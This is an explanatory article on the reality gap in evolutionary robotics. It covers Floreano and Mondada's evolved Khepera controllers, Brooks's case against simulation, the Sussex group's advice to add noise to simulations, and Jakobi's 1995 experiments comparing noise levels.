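# The reality gap in evolutionary robotics and minimal simulation with noise envelopes

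## Evolving a robot's controller, and why it was done in simulation

Evolutionary robotics uses repeated selection and random variation to design robot controllers, and sometimes robot bodies. A controller is the program or neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. The engineer writes a procedure for scoring controllers instead of writing a controller directly. Starting from a population of random controllers, a computer repeatedly breeds new ones from those that score best. Groups at the University of Sussex, in Lausanne and in Italy did much of the early work in the first half of the 1990s.

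Testing every candidate on a real robot was too slow, so most groups tested them on a simulated robot and loaded only the winner onto the real one, where it often did badly. Researchers call the difference between a controller's performance in simulation and its performance on the real robot the reality gap. Later in the decade, Nick Jakobi of Sussex proposed making the simulation deliberately crude and randomising everything in it that could not be trusted. Roboticists still work on the problem, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) surveys its causes and remedies.

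Researchers turned to evolving controllers because designing them by hand seemed to be reaching its limits. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, argued that nobody can foresee all the ways a robot's parts will interact with the world and with each other. The difficulty grows with the number of possible interactions between modules, which rises much faster than the number of modules. Going from five modules to ten, for example, raises the number of pairs from ten to forty-five. Harvey and his colleagues reasoned that selection can produce the design instead, if one can score how well a robot does its task.

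### One generation, step by step

The usual robot in these experiments was the Khepera, which Mondada, Franzi and Ienne introduced in *Mobile Robot Miniaturization* (1993). It is a cylinder about 5.8 cm across (its makers give 5.5 cm) and 3 cm high, weighs 70 g, and is small enough for a whole experiment to fit on a desk. It has two wheels, each with its own motor. Eight infrared sensors, six at the front and two at the back, detect objects within about 8 cm by emitting light and measuring how much comes back. They can also measure ambient light.

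Floreano and Mondada (1994) evolved a controller for a Khepera robot in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, which became a standard example of the method. Unusually, they ran the whole process on the real robot. It had to drive around a looping corridor without touching the walls. The corridor measured 80 by 50 cm on the outside and was 8 to 12 cm wide.

The controller was a very small neural network. Eight inputs, one for each sensor, connect directly to two outputs, one for each motor. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the sensor speeds up or slows down the motor. The outputs also feed back into the output layer, so each motor command depends partly on the one before. The network has sixteen weights between sensors and motors, plus a few more numbers for the feedback and the two output thresholds. Researchers write these numbers in a row and call the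 resulting string a chromosome or genotype, by analogy with biology.

A genetic algorithm works on a population of such strings. Floreano and Mondada started with 80 of them, filled with small random numbers. The computer took the first string, set the weights of the network accordingly, and let the network drive the robot for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds each, or 24 seconds in all. During that time it computed a score from a fitness function, the formula that defines what counts as good behaviour:

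Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

All three variables run from 0 to 1. V is the average speed at which the wheels turn, Δv is the difference between the two wheels' speeds, taking direction into account, and i is the reading of the most active infrared sensor. The first factor rewards speed, the second straight movement and the third distance from walls. Because the factors are multiplied, a robot cannot get a good score from one of them alone. If it spins on the spot, its wheels turn fast but in opposite directions, so Δv goes to 1 and the score to zero. A robot that stands still in open space also gets zero. One that drives at 60% of full speed with a slight curve (Δv = 0.04) and a wall at moderate distance (i = 0.3) gets 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Because of the square root, even a difference of 0.01 between the wheels lowers the score by a tenth.

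After scoring all 80 strings, the computer chose parents by roulette-wheel selection, in which a string's chance of being picked is proportional to its rescaled fitness. It then copied the parents and varied the copies by crossover and mutation. Crossover, applied with a probability of 0.1, swapped everything beyond a randomly chosen point between two strings. Mutation, with a probability of 0.2, shifted a number on the string by a random amount. This produced a new population of 80, and the cycle began again.

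Meeden and Kumar (1998), in *Trends in Evolutionary Robotics*, point out that selection alone fills the population with copies of the best string from the first generation, while mutation alone produces a random walk. Together they steadily improve scores, and recombination widens the search. Neural networks suit this process because a small change to their weights usually makes a small change in behaviour, so a good controller tends to have other good controllers nearby. Harvey and his colleagues preferred networks to high-level programs partly for this reason.

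In Floreano and Mondada's experiment, each candidate had one run per generation. A single run can mislead, because they found that in the early generations whether a robot hit a wall depended largely on the luck of its starting position. Many later experiments therefore gave each candidate several separate runs, called trials, and used the average as its score. The whole scoring of one candidate is called an evaluation. Averaging is a simple way to make selection favour a controller that does well on every trial over one that does brilliantly on two and crashes on the third.

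By about the fiftieth generation, the best controllers drove the robot smoothly around the corridor without touching the walls, and they kept working under different lighting, among unfamiliar objects and on other Kheperas. They also outperformed the Braitenberg vehicle, a well-known hand-designed circuit for the same task, which stalls when two sensors on opposite sides are equally active. The evolved networks used their feedback connections to get out of that situation.

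Two of the results matter for what follows because the experimenters had not specified them. The Khepera is round and drives equally well in both directions, but in every run the controllers came to drive with the six-sensor side in front. Although the robot could travel at 80 mm per second, the best controllers never exceeded 48, even when evolution continued for another hundred generations. Floreano and Mondada attribute this to the sensors and motors updating only every 300 milliseconds. At full speed the robot would have covered 24 mm between readings, in a corridor that left it only a few centimetres to spare. Selection had adapted the controllers to the hardware's timing, even though the fitness function did not include it.

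### The cost of testing on a real robot

Evolution took a long time for such a simple behaviour. The robot drove at random for 5 seconds between candidates, so that a controller would not start in a good or bad position left by the previous one. Including this, each candidate took 29 seconds, so a generation of 80 took about 39 minutes and a hundred generations took 65 hours.

If Floreano and Mondada had given each candidate four trials instead of one, the same experiment would have taken nearly eleven days. Other runs on real robots took similarly long. Meeden and Kumar describe a later ten-day experiment by Floreano and Mondada, in which a Khepera learned to return to a charging area before its simulated battery ran out. At Sussex, evolving a simple visual discrimination on a purpose-built gantry robot took 36 hours.

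Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, used the 65-hour figure to consider harder tasks, which might need thousands or even millions of generations. At 39 minutes per generation, a thousand generations would take 27 days, ten thousand about nine months, and a million 74 years. Those figures cover a single run, and researchers normally want several runs before drawing conclusions because evolution depends on chance. More robots in parallel would shorten the wait, but each would need its own arena and someone to look after it.

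Power was also a problem. The Khepera's batteries lasted thirty minutes, less than one generation, so Floreano and Mondada powered the robot through a light overhead cable with rotating contacts. A cable works in a small box on a table but is much less practical for a robot that has to travel. The hardware also had to survive many collisions, because most controllers in the early generations are bad. The Khepera survived weeks of driving into walls, but Floreano and Mondada thought that most robots of the time would have broken down, and gave this as one reason why so few people had tried evolution on real machines.

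The robot must also be repositioned between trials. Five seconds of random driving is enough when any starting point is as good as another. If every trial has to begin at the entrance to a maze, somebody must carry the robot there or build a machine to do it, and a run of the size described above has 8,000 evaluations. Scoring can also be difficult. Floreano and Mondada chose a fitness function that needs only the robot's own wheel speeds and sensor readings, but a task such as approaching a target usually requires an external way to measure the robot's position.

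A simulation avoids all of these problems. It can run faster than real time, nothing in it wears out, and starting a new trial means resetting a few variables. Harvey and his colleagues concluded in 1992 that most evaluations would have to be done in simulation, though they had "strong doubts about its long term viability", especially once robots began to use vision, which was very slow to simulate on the computers of the time. Floreano and Mondada were more sceptical. They thought that a really good simulator could cost more in programmers' time than a robot, and that even then nobody could guarantee that controllers evolved in it would work on a real robot. Rodney Brooks of MIT had already warned that controllers evolved in simulation would almost certainly fail on real robots.

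### Why selection finds a simulator's mistakes

The reality gap can be far larger than the simulator's average error suggests. When the simulator is 5% off, the robot sometimes does about 5% worse, but it can do much worse because of the difference between random and systematic error.

Random error changes unpredictably from one moment to the next. A simulated sensor might read a little high on one time step and a little low on the following one. Systematic error is the same every time the same situation comes up, as when simulated wheels never slip, or a wall is invisible from one particular angle. For any one controller, then:

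score in simulation = real performance + systematic error + random error

Random error can mislead selection, since the top scorer among 80 candidates has probably had some luck. But its offspring do not inherit that luck. They face fresh random errors, which largely cancel out over many trials and generations. Systematic error persists because it depends on the controller's behaviour, which is encoded in its string. If a behaviour earns undeserved points, offspring that inherit the behaviour earn them too. A simulator whose noise is consistently too strong or too weak also has a systematic error.

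Suppose a simulation of Floreano and Mondada's corridor has a small error in its geometry, so that a robot pressed against a wall at one particular angle gets almost no signal from its infrared sensors. Suppose also that the simulated wheels keep turning when the robot is stuck. A controller that finds this angle and pushes against the wall has V = 0.9, Δv = 0 and i = 0.05, for a score of about 0.86. The careful driver from the earlier example scores 0.34. On the real robot, the sensors would detect the wall, i would be about 0.95, and the pushing controller's score would drop to under 0.05.

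The flaw affects only one angle, so a test of the simulator's average accuracy might well miss it. But selection can act on it once a single candidate comes across it. If that candidate scores two and a half times the average, it will leave about two and a half copies in the next generation and six in the one after. At that rate, ignoring mutation, its descendants could fill a population of 80 within five generations. Further mutations then improve the pushing.

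An engineer writing the controller by hand would probably never notice the mistake. They would try perhaps a few dozen ways of making the robot turn away from walls, none of which would involve leaning on a wall at an odd angle, so the same simulator could serve them well. An evolutionary run tries thousands of controllers, most of which no engineer would have thought of, and selects them only by their score. In their 2015 review *Evolutionary robotics*, Stéphane Doncieux and colleagues tell researchers not to draw conclusions about a real robot from an evolved simulation without discussing whether the model suits the question, because evolution may have exploited features that only the model has.

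The same process gave the real Khepera its front end and its cruising speed. Selection picked up regularities of the physical robot, so they were still present after the experiment ended. In a simulator, some of the regularities come from the programmer's mistakes and shortcuts.

Jean-Baptiste Mouret and two colleagues later mapped the effect directly in *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013). They used a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints and a family of gaits that depended on only two numbers, so they could plot fitness as a landscape over a square, once for the simulator and once for the real robot. The two landscapes differed greatly. Gaits in one corner of the square had high fitness in simulation and very low fitness in reality, partly because a robot close to losing its balance is very sensitive to small inaccuracies, which made the less stable gaits the hardest to simulate.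 Yet many other gaits scored above 900 mm in both landscapes, about as well as gaits that people had tuned by hand. The simulator was good enough for some controllers to work on the real robot, but nobody could distinguish them from the ones in the bad corner by simulated fitness alone.

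## Brooks's case against simulation and the first answers to it

In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, Brooks (1991) warned about the difference between simulated and real fitness more than twenty years before Mouret and his colleagues mapped it. He presented the paper in Paris in December 1991, at the first European conference on artificial life. Much of that field's work dealt with creatures that existed only inside a computer, and Brooks asked what would happen if someone used its methods to program real mobile robots.

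### Problems that no real robot has

Brooks worried that simulation would lead people to work on problems that do not arise with real robots. His example is two robots that meet in a corridor and deadlock. Suppose both run the same program, which makes a robot back away from an obstacle, wait two seconds and drive forward again. In a simulator without randomness, they would move in unison and keep meeting at the same spot forever. Real robots would soon fall out of step, because no two motors are exactly alike and no robot backs up in a perfectly straight line.

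A researcher who had only the simulator might spend weeks devising a rule for which robot gives way. An evolutionary run would also favour such a rule, since candidates that broke the deadlock would outscore those that did not. This mainly wastes time, because a controller with a pointless give-way rule may still work on a real robot. It is worse when the simulator omits a problem that real robots do have. If simulated wheels never slip, for example, selection does not favour controllers that can cope with slip.

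In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey warn of both mistakes. They also repeat the roboticist Tim Smithers's complaint that his colleagues had debased the word "simulation", and add that many programs called simulations modelled imaginary robots.

### Sensors, motors and models of the world

Brooks's better-known objection concerns programs that address a real problem. He saw "a real danger (in fact, a near certainty)" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones, because real sensing and movement differ from the simulated versions and have dynamics that are very hard to simulate.

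Brooks wrote that sensors deliver at best "a fuzzy approximation to what they are apparently measuring", and often something completely different. A simulation can easily imitate the fuzziness by adding a random number to each reading, but readings of something completely different are much harder to imitate. A sonar sensor, for instance, measures distance by timing an echo. If the sound hits a smooth wall at a slant, it bounces away and may return only after hitting something else, so the sensor indicates open space where there is a wall. Unlike random noise, this error depends on the wall's surface and angle, and it recurs whenever the robot returns to the same position.

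In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* (1990), Brooks gives an example from his laboratory. Jonathan Connell found that his robot's compass indicated a different north in different parts of its working area. The reading at any one place stayed the same over time, but nobody could predict it without taking a compass there. To simulate the robot, a programmer would have to measure the compass error everywhere or leave it out. If they left it out, a controller that learned to steer by the simulated compass would take wrong turns in the real building.

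Motors cause similar trouble. A motor command sets what the wheels should do, but the robot's movement also depends on the floor, the battery and momentum. Small errors add up. A robot that turns two degrees too far at each of ten corners ends up pointing 20 degrees off course, and one metre later it is 34 cm to the side of where it should be. From there its sensors pick up a different part of the room, so the controller gives different commands, and the real run moves further away from the simulated one.

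These objections fit the wider programme of Brooks's group at MIT, which built robots that acted without a detailed internal model of their surroundings. The group wired simple behaviours directly from sensors to motors, then added more complex behaviours in layers that could suppress the ones below. Brooks argued that a robot with an internal model has to match each noisy reading to a map made from earlier noisy readings, without knowing exactly how far it has moved in between. A robot without a model can avoid much of this problem by responding to how its readings change as it moves. For example, an engineer can define wall following as keeping three sonar readings within certain ranges, without specifying the wall's position.

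Brooks thought that even Shakey, a late-1960s robot famous for planning with a world model, supported his case. It worked because its builders had arranged its rooms so that only a few kinds of situation could come up, and because its basic actions were really tight feedback loops between sensors and motors.

A simulator is a world model that belongs to the programmer rather than the robot. Brooks complained that a short string of bits could usually describe the whole state of a simulated world, which is impossible for a real room. His own kind of robot was especially hard to simulate because its controller reacted directly to the details of its sensor readings, so any error in those details could change what the robot did.

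Brooks's "near certainty" came from experience building robots. He had not tested evolved controllers both in simulation and on real robots. Jakobi and colleagues suspected that his robots had been very different from the Khepera they used. Attila, which Brooks's group was building in 1990, had six legs, ten processors and more than 150 sensors.

The early attempts at transfer that Jakobi and colleagues review had mixed results. Miglino, Nafasi and Taylor evolved controllers in a very crude model of a Lego robot, and the real robot behaved quite differently. Mondada and Verschure, who used a learning algorithm instead of evolution, got similar behaviour from a simulated and a real Khepera, but the real one was much less robust and needed far more learning steps. Jakobi and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of noise in the simulation.

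Yamauchi and Beer did better with a larger robot that recognised landmarks by sonar. It behaved much as it had in the manufacturer's simulator, though a little less successfully. Adrian Thompson also had considerable success with a cumbersome robot and a rather crude sonar model with added noise. Because these few cases involve different robots and tasks, they cannot show which factor led to success. But they do show that failure was not a near certainty, even for robots less convenient than the Khepera.

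### How Brooks planned to use simulation

Brooks accepted that evolution would have to run mostly in simulation, and much of his paper is a plan for doing so. The "near certainty" sentence, from the same paper, sounds like a rejection of simulation when quoted alone.

Brooks wanted to use genetic programming, a method that evolves the text of a program instead of a list of numbers. He designed a language, GEN, whose programs could be translated automatically into the language his group already used for its robots. He estimated that, to compete with hand-written code, evolution would have to produce programs ten to a hundred times more complex than anyone had reported in any field. A search of that size would be hopeless if every candidate had to be tested on a robot.

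Brooks made two suggestions for getting programs evolved in simulation to work on real robots. One was to put so much variance into the simulator that programs would need adaptive elements, which are parts that adjust themselves while the robot is running. A program that recalibrated itself would then score better than one with fixed settings suited to one exact set of sensors, and it might also adjust to the difference between the simulated sensors and the real ones.

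He also suggested evolving the simulator itself, keeping the versions that best matched the real robot's behaviour. Other researchers later built methods that use robot data to correct a simulator.

Brooks tested neither suggestion in the paper, which reports no completed experiment. His own simulator had no explicit model of noise. The paper gives good reasons to expect trouble and some promising ideas for avoiding it, but no evidence about how well those ideas work.

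### The Sussex recommendations

Phil Husbands, Inman Harvey and Dave Cliff at Sussex also expected to rely on simulation for a while, and in several papers from 1992 and 1993 they described how to build a simulator that deserved some trust.

Harvey and colleagues wanted programmers to base the simulated sensors and motors on careful measurements from the real robot. They also recommended testing evolved controllers on the robot at regular intervals and correcting the simulator wherever its results differed seriously from the robot's behaviour. Where a part was too difficult to model, they suggested connecting the real component to the computer, feeding it simulated signals and reading its response. They noted that the simulation has to reproduce the world as the robot senses it, so the colour of the walls can be left out if the robot has only touch sensors.

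"Above all", they wanted noise at every level. In their own simulations they added it to the robot's movements and to each unit of the neural network, so a robot that always started from the same place faced a different situation on every run. They argued that noise also makes fitness change more gradually from one candidate to its neighbours, which helps evolution find improvements. Noise was one of their reasons for disagreeing with Brooks about what to evolve, because an engineer can easily justify random disturbances in a network that stands for a physical circuit, but it is hard to say what they would mean in a high-level program.

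Harvey and colleagues also expected neural networks to tolerate inaccuracy. If a network can work with noisy signals, it can also work with a modest difference between simulation and reality, which acts as more noise. They limited this claim to discrepancies that "are not too big", but did not specify a threshold.

Jakobi and colleagues also list a recommendation to add more noise to the simulation than the real robot has, to blur the simulator's faults. They trace it to a 1992 paper by Husbands and Harvey and a 1993 paper by all three Sussex researchers. A controller that copes with the extra uncertainty may also cope with the move to reality. Jakobi and colleagues call the added noise an envelope of noise, and this was the first form of the idea.

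The earlier example of a wall that is nearly invisible from one angle shows how the blurring could work. In that example, the pushing controller scored 0.86 and the careful driver 0.34. Suppose the programmer adds random jitter to the simulated robot's heading, so that the pushing robot is at the blind angle only a fifth of the time. The rest of the time, its sensors detect the wall and it scores about 0.05. Its average drops to 0.2 × 0.86 + 0.8 × 0.05, or about 0.21, so the careful driver wins if the jitter does not lower its score much.

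The method works here because the fault is narrow. A little jitter from moment to moment would not hide a broader fault, such as simulated wheels that never slip, because it averages out over a run and leaves the wheels just as reliable as before. Extra noise also makes the simulator less realistic, so selection might favour controllers that depend on the noise.

The Sussex group also favoured robust controllers by changing how they combined the scores from several runs. In one experiment, a simulated robot with six touch sensors had to roam a cluttered office, and its score was the area its path enclosed. When Harvey and colleagues used the average of a candidate's runs as its fitness, average performance was better but the worst runs were very poor. When they used the worst run instead, the worst and average scores were much closer together. A candidate that scores 60, 60, 60 and 4 has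 a higher average than one that scores 40, 38, 42 and 36, but scoring by the worst run selects the second, which an engineer would rather put on a robot.

When the group published these recommendations in 1992, it had not yet tested them on a robot. The experiments used a simulated version of a machine built at Sussex, and direct calibration against the real one had only just begun. The results showed that noise and strict scoring produce controllers that are robust in simulation, but did not show that those controllers would work on the real robot.

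### Evolving on real hardware

The other obvious answer to Brooks was to evolve controllers on real hardware, as Floreano and Mondada did. When Cliff, Harvey and Husbands wrote *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics* (1993), they knew of only one group, Lewis, Fagg and Solidum, that had used a genetic algorithm to evolve neural controllers for a real robot. The group had evolved circuits that gave a six-legged robot a stable gait, but people had to watch each candidate walk and judge it. They could do this for short walking tests, but hardly for thousands of longer trials.

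The Sussex group wanted to leave simulation sooner than it had planned because simulating vision took so much computation. Evolving a simulated robot with just two light sensors, in an empty round arena with black walls and a white floor and ceiling, typically took about 24 hours per run on a workstation of the time. The computation needed to simulate the images would rise steeply in a more complicated room. The group's 36-hour run on real equipment involved a different task, but the comparison suggests that simulation had lost most of its speed advantage for robots with vision. Its remaining practical benefit was that the group could run eight simulated populations at once on eight workstations.

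Cliff and colleagues built their equipment to run for long periods without human help. The "robot" was a small camera pointing down at a tilted mirror. Both hung from a gantry, a motorized frame that moved them above a miniature landscape. Rotating the mirror changed the direction of view. The controller ran on a separate computer, which received the camera images and sent commands to the motors.

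This arrangement solved several practical problems of testing on a robot. The cables did not tangle and there was no battery to run down. The motors could place the robot to within a millimetre, so the computer could return it to its starting point and always had its position for calculating the score, though the controller did not have that information. The experimenters could also slow everything down if the computer needed more time for each decision. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing The Light*, used this equipment to evolve visually guided controllers in the real world.

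The gantry dealt with Brooks's objection much better for sensing than for movement. Its images came from a real camera and real light, with all their irregularities. But it moved much more accurately than a robot on wheels, and the group planned to add artificial noise to the motor commands if it wanted any. A controller evolved on the gantry would still have to cope with less accurate movement before it could drive an ordinary robot.

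Stefano Nolfi and colleagues (1994) began evolution in a simulated Khepera and finished it on the physical robot. For the simulation, they had recorded real sensor readings in various positions. According to Jakobi and colleagues, the controllers transferred poorly at first, but a few more generations on the real Khepera made them successful and robust. At Floreano and Mondada's pace, five generations take a little over three hours, a twentieth of their whole run.

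Jakobi and colleagues blamed the poor initial transfer on the recorded readings, which were probably taken at points too far apart, and too few times at each point, to capture how the sensors vary. If so, a better simulation might have made the last stage of evolution, on the real robot, unnecessary. The result is still encouraging for the mixed method, because the simulation had apparently brought the population close enough to a working controller that a short period of real evolution could produce one.

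There is no guarantee that this will always happen. If a whole population has come to depend on the same simulator fault, a few generations may not be enough to find a different strategy. The method still needs a robot that can run unattended and survive bad controllers, although it should produce fewer bad controllers than a run that starts from random networks. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* recommends the hybrid approach as perhaps the best compromise between speed and accuracy, but notes that it only reduces the problem of matching simulation to reality.

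### When an accurate simulation costs more than it saves

All these answers take time, either on the robot or in building the simulator. *Challenges in Evolving Controllers for Physical Robots* (Mataric and Cliff, 1996) surveys the field and its unsolved problems. Jakobi (1997) cites it for the point that testing on real robots is prohibitively slow. But a simulation accurate enough to trust may take so long to build and run that it saves no time.

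A little algebra makes the dilemma clearer. Let B be the time it takes to build and check the simulator, r the time for one evaluation on the robot, and s the time for one in simulation. For N evaluations, simulation is quicker only if

B + N × s < N × r, or N > B / (r − s)

If r is 29 seconds, as in Floreano and Mondada's experiment, a simulator that takes 500 hours to build and runs ten times as fast as the robot begins to save time after about 69,000 evaluations. That is between eight and nine runs the size of theirs, so the simulator could be worthwhile for a laboratory that plans many experiments with the same robot.

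Suppose the programmers add detail until one simulated evaluation takes 26 seconds. Even if the extra detail took no time to write, the simulator would need to run 600,000 evaluations, or 75 such runs, to save as much time as it took to build. If it became as slow as the robot, it would never save any time. Running evaluations in parallel on more computers reduces the effective value of s but not B.

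Both numbers tend to grow with the difficulty of the task. A robot with a camera needs a more detailed simulation than one with eight short-range sensors, and each new kind of object adds interactions that somebody has to measure and check. Harder tasks also need more evaluations, so testing every candidate on a robot becomes less practical too. Jakobi avoided this problem by dropping the assumption that a simulation has to be accurate for controllers evolved in it to work in reality.

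## The 1995 Khepera experiment with too little noise and too much

Before Jakobi stopped trying to make simulations accurate, he helped build an accurate one and used it to test how much its noise mattered. He and his colleagues evolved thirty controllers for a simulated Khepera: ten without noise, ten with the amount of noise they had measured on the real robot, and ten with twice that amount. They loaded the controllers onto the real robot and compared its behaviour with the simulation. The experiment tested several of the Sussex group's own recommendations, including to add more noise than the real robot has.

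### A simulator built from measurements

The researchers used elementary physics to write general equations for the sensors and wheels, then chose the constants that best reproduced readings taken from the real Khepera in known situations. Computing the equations takes longer than looking up values in a table of recorded readings, as Nolfi and colleagues had done, but the equations also give values for positions and arenas that nobody has measured.

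To simulate an infrared sensor, the program traced ten straight rays, fanned out over 180 degrees, and found where each one met an object. The reading was a sum over the ten rays:

I = Σ cos θ × (a / d² + b)

Here d is the distance to the object and θ is the angle at which the ray leaves the sensor, so objects that are near or straight ahead affect the reading most. The measurements gave a = 3515 and b = −91.4. If the distances are in centimetres, a ray pointing straight ahead adds 787 to the reading when the object is 2 cm away, 128 at 4 cm and nothing at just over 6 cm.

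Ambient light needed a more complicated model because it also bounces off the walls. The researchers treated a 60-watt desk lamp as five points of light, with the middle one brightest. For each sensor, the program calculated which of these points had a clear line to it, then added the light reflected from surrounding surfaces.

The Khepera regulates its wheel speeds with a PID controller, which compares each wheel's actual speed with the commanded speed and corrects the motor according to the present error, the accumulated past error and how quickly the error is changing. The simulator modelled this controller in steps of 100 milliseconds. The simulated movements matched the robot's best when the constants for the three corrections were 3800, 800 and 100, the same values the real controller uses. This is a good sign that the wheel model was sound.

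The researchers chose what to model partly by intuition and partly through early trials. For instance, they modelled the distance to an object but not its height. They also ignored differences between individual sensors and used a simple bell curve for the noise rather than reproducing each sensor's exact pattern of errors.

### Two tasks and three noise levels

In the first task, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible without hitting anything. It started near the centre of a 50 cm by 50 cm arena containing four cardboard cylinders. The fitness function rewarded fast, straight driving, much like Floreano and Mondada's, but had no separate factor for keeping away from walls. In such a cluttered arena, a robot has to avoid obstacles anyway to drive fast and straight. Left and right turns cancelled out in the measure of straightness, because the researchers wanted controllers that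 could turn both ways.

In the second task, the robot started at one end of a 110 by 70 cm arena, facing a random direction, and had to reach the desk lamp at the other end. The program squared the robot's distance from the lamp at every time step, added up the squares and took the reciprocal as the score. A robot that reached the lamp early and stayed there therefore scored best.

Jakobi and colleagues ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level. Each run had a population of 64 neural networks and lasted for 1,000 evaluations, each the average of two trials of 20 simulated seconds. The trials of one run would have taken about eleven hours on the real robot, not counting repositioning. On the workstation, a run took 40 minutes for obstacle avoidance and an hour for light seeking. All thirty runs took about 25 hours of computing, whereas the real robot would have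 had to drive continuously for two weeks.

At the lowest noise level, the researchers added no random errors to the simulated sensors and motors. At the middle level, they added random errors with the same standard deviation, or typical size, as those they had measured on the real robot. At the highest level, they doubled that standard deviation.

### How closely the robot matched the simulation

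The researchers gave each of the thirty controllers two marks out of 10. One was for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulated behaviour. The other was for the quality of the behaviour in simulation, judged by how robust it was and how near it came to the ideal strategy. The averages were:

| Task and mark | No noise | Observed noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance, match with robot | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
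| Light seeking, match with robot | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Obstacle avoidance, quality | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Light seeking, quality | 6.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

In both tasks, behavior in simulation best matched behavior on the real Khepera when the simulation had as much noise as the robot. Controllers evolved without noise usually behaved more erratically on the robot than in simulation. Nine of the ten controllers evolved with twice the robot's noise were steadier or less responsive on the robot than in simulation.

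Once the researchers had a good model, they never saw a controller behave completely differently on the real robot than in simulation. Brooks's prediction therefore did not hold for these tasks, though the researchers thought the Khepera was probably far easier to simulate accurately than many other robots.

The scores are less precise than they look, because the experimenters marked the controllers subjectively and do not report hiding the noise level from the markers. They thought an objective measure might be possible but could not see what it would look like. There were also only five runs for each combination of task and noise level. In t-tests on the published marks, observed noise is not significantly better than no noise or double noise for either task alone, but it is significantly better than both when the tasks are pooled. The pooled average match scores are 5.9 without noise,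 7.9 with observed noise and 6.1 with double noise. With so few runs, one controller can change an average considerably. Without a single light-seeker that scored 2 out of 10, the double-noise average for that task would be 6.25 instead of 5.4.

A controller can also behave the same way on the robot as in simulation without doing the task well. One light-seeker evolved with observed noise scored 10 for the match between its simulated and real behaviour, which looked identical, but only 5 for the quality of that behaviour.

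Noise affected quality partly because each evaluation had only two trials. Without noise, selection tended to produce "hit or miss" strategies, which did extremely well from some starting positions and extremely badly from others. Two lucky starts were enough to give such a controller a high score. Noise made these strategies miss more often, so they lost their advantage. With double noise, the same controller could get very different scores in two evaluations, and selection had trouble telling good controllers from lucky ones. Observed noise gave the best quality as well as the best match between simulation and reality, but Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey thought this was probably a coincidence. More trials per evaluation might well change which noise level gives the best quality.

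### The robot that turned exactly ninety degrees

Two of the failures are more informative than the averages. In the first, a controller evolved without noise drove the robot round the room by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The simulated robot always reacted identically to the same situation, so it could repeat a closed circuit indefinitely. It drove fast, mostly in straight lines, and scored well.

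The robot's neural network did not respond to objects on one side. This did no harm in simulation because the robot's route never brought it close to an obstacle on that side. A controller that responded to objects on both sides would have scored no higher, so selection did not favour one.

The real Khepera never responds exactly the same way twice, so its small turning errors added up. It still drove and turned much as it had in simulation, but it could not keep to its circuit and eventually drifted into something on its blind side.

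Even a little noise in the simulation would have broken up the circuit and exposed the blind side during evolution. The Sussex group recommended noise at every level with this kind of failure in mind.

### The light-seeker that needed noise

The second failure was a light-seeker evolved with double noise. In simulation it approached the lamp almost ideally, if a little unsteadily. On the real robot it jittered rapidly from side to side, crept towards the lamp, and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

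The network used two light sensors, one on each side of the robot, and each drove the wheel on the opposite side. If only the left sensor detected light, the right wheel turned and swung the robot to the left, towards the lamp. The robot could drive straight ahead only when both sensors received enough light.

But the two sensors pointed so far apart that when the robot faced the lamp directly, each caught only a little light. The network's inputs were divided into bands, and a reading in the lowest band did not drive the wheel. With little noise, the two readings were never both above that band, so the robot swung one way, then the other, and stayed where it was. With double noise, random errors occasionally pushed both readings above it at once, so both wheels turned and the robot moved forward.

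The frequency of the forward pushes depends sharply on the amount of noise, as an invented example shows. Suppose a sensor's reading must rise by at least two standard deviations of the real robot's noise to leave the lowest band. At the real noise level, this happens in about 2.3% of each sensor's readings. If the errors are independent, both sensors leave the band together about once in 1,900 readings, or once every three minutes at ten readings a second. If the noise is doubled, the same rise is only one standard deviation. Each sensor then leaves the band in 16% of readings, and both do so together about once in 40 readings, or every four seconds. In this example, moving from the simulator to the robot halves the noise and makes the forward pushes almost fifty times rarer.

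This controller used noise as part of its mechanism. Individual errors were unpredictable, but every trial in every generation had the same amount of noise, so a controller could evolve to depend on it as easily as on wheels that never slip. If the real robot lacks that noise, the controller has evolved to exploit an inaccuracy in the simulator.

The result counts against the simplest version of the Sussex advice, that extra noise makes a controller more robust whatever else is wrong with the simulator. Jakobi and colleagues still claimed some support, which they called inconclusive, for the idea that noise can blur a simulator's faults. Their simulator ignored the differences between sensors and the exact pattern of their errors, yet most of its controllers behaved much the same on the robot. But that evidence comes mainly from noise at the observed level, and doubling the noise made the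 average match between simulation and robot worse.

### Noise of the right size but the wrong kind

Miglino, Lund and Nolfi were simulating the Khepera at the same time. In *Evolving Mobile Robots in Simulated and Real Environments* (1995), they built their model from samples the robot took of its surroundings with its own sensors and motors. This method can pick up differences between individual sensors, which the Sussex equations left out. They found that noise they called "conservative" significantly reduced the performance gap between simulation and reality. As in Nolfi's 1994 experiment, a few more generations on the real robot could make up for any remaining drop. Meyer, Husbands and Harvey report in their survey *Evolutionary Robotics* that the networks had no hidden units and avoided obstacles efficiently on the real Khepera.

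Further evolution on the robot may make the choice of noise less important. A later experiment, in *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots*, compared three setups. In a task where robots had to find and stay in a target area, 3.8% of evaluations succeeded with conservative noise, 6.3% with no noise and 4.2% with real sensor samples, and the differences were not statistically significant. The robots were still evolving during these measurements, so the figures do not show how well each kind of controller worked when first transferred from the simulator.

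In *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* (1998), Lisa Meeden looked more closely at sensor errors. Simulators normally gave each sensor a random error independent of its neighbours' errors. Meeden placed two light sensors an inch apart, with separate circuit boards and batteries, and recorded them once a second for a minute. Their fluctuations had a correlation of 5% with a bulb one foot away, 85% with the bulb at two feet, and 98% in a room with the lights off and the shades drawn. Neighbouring pixels in a video image also fluctuated together, though much less.

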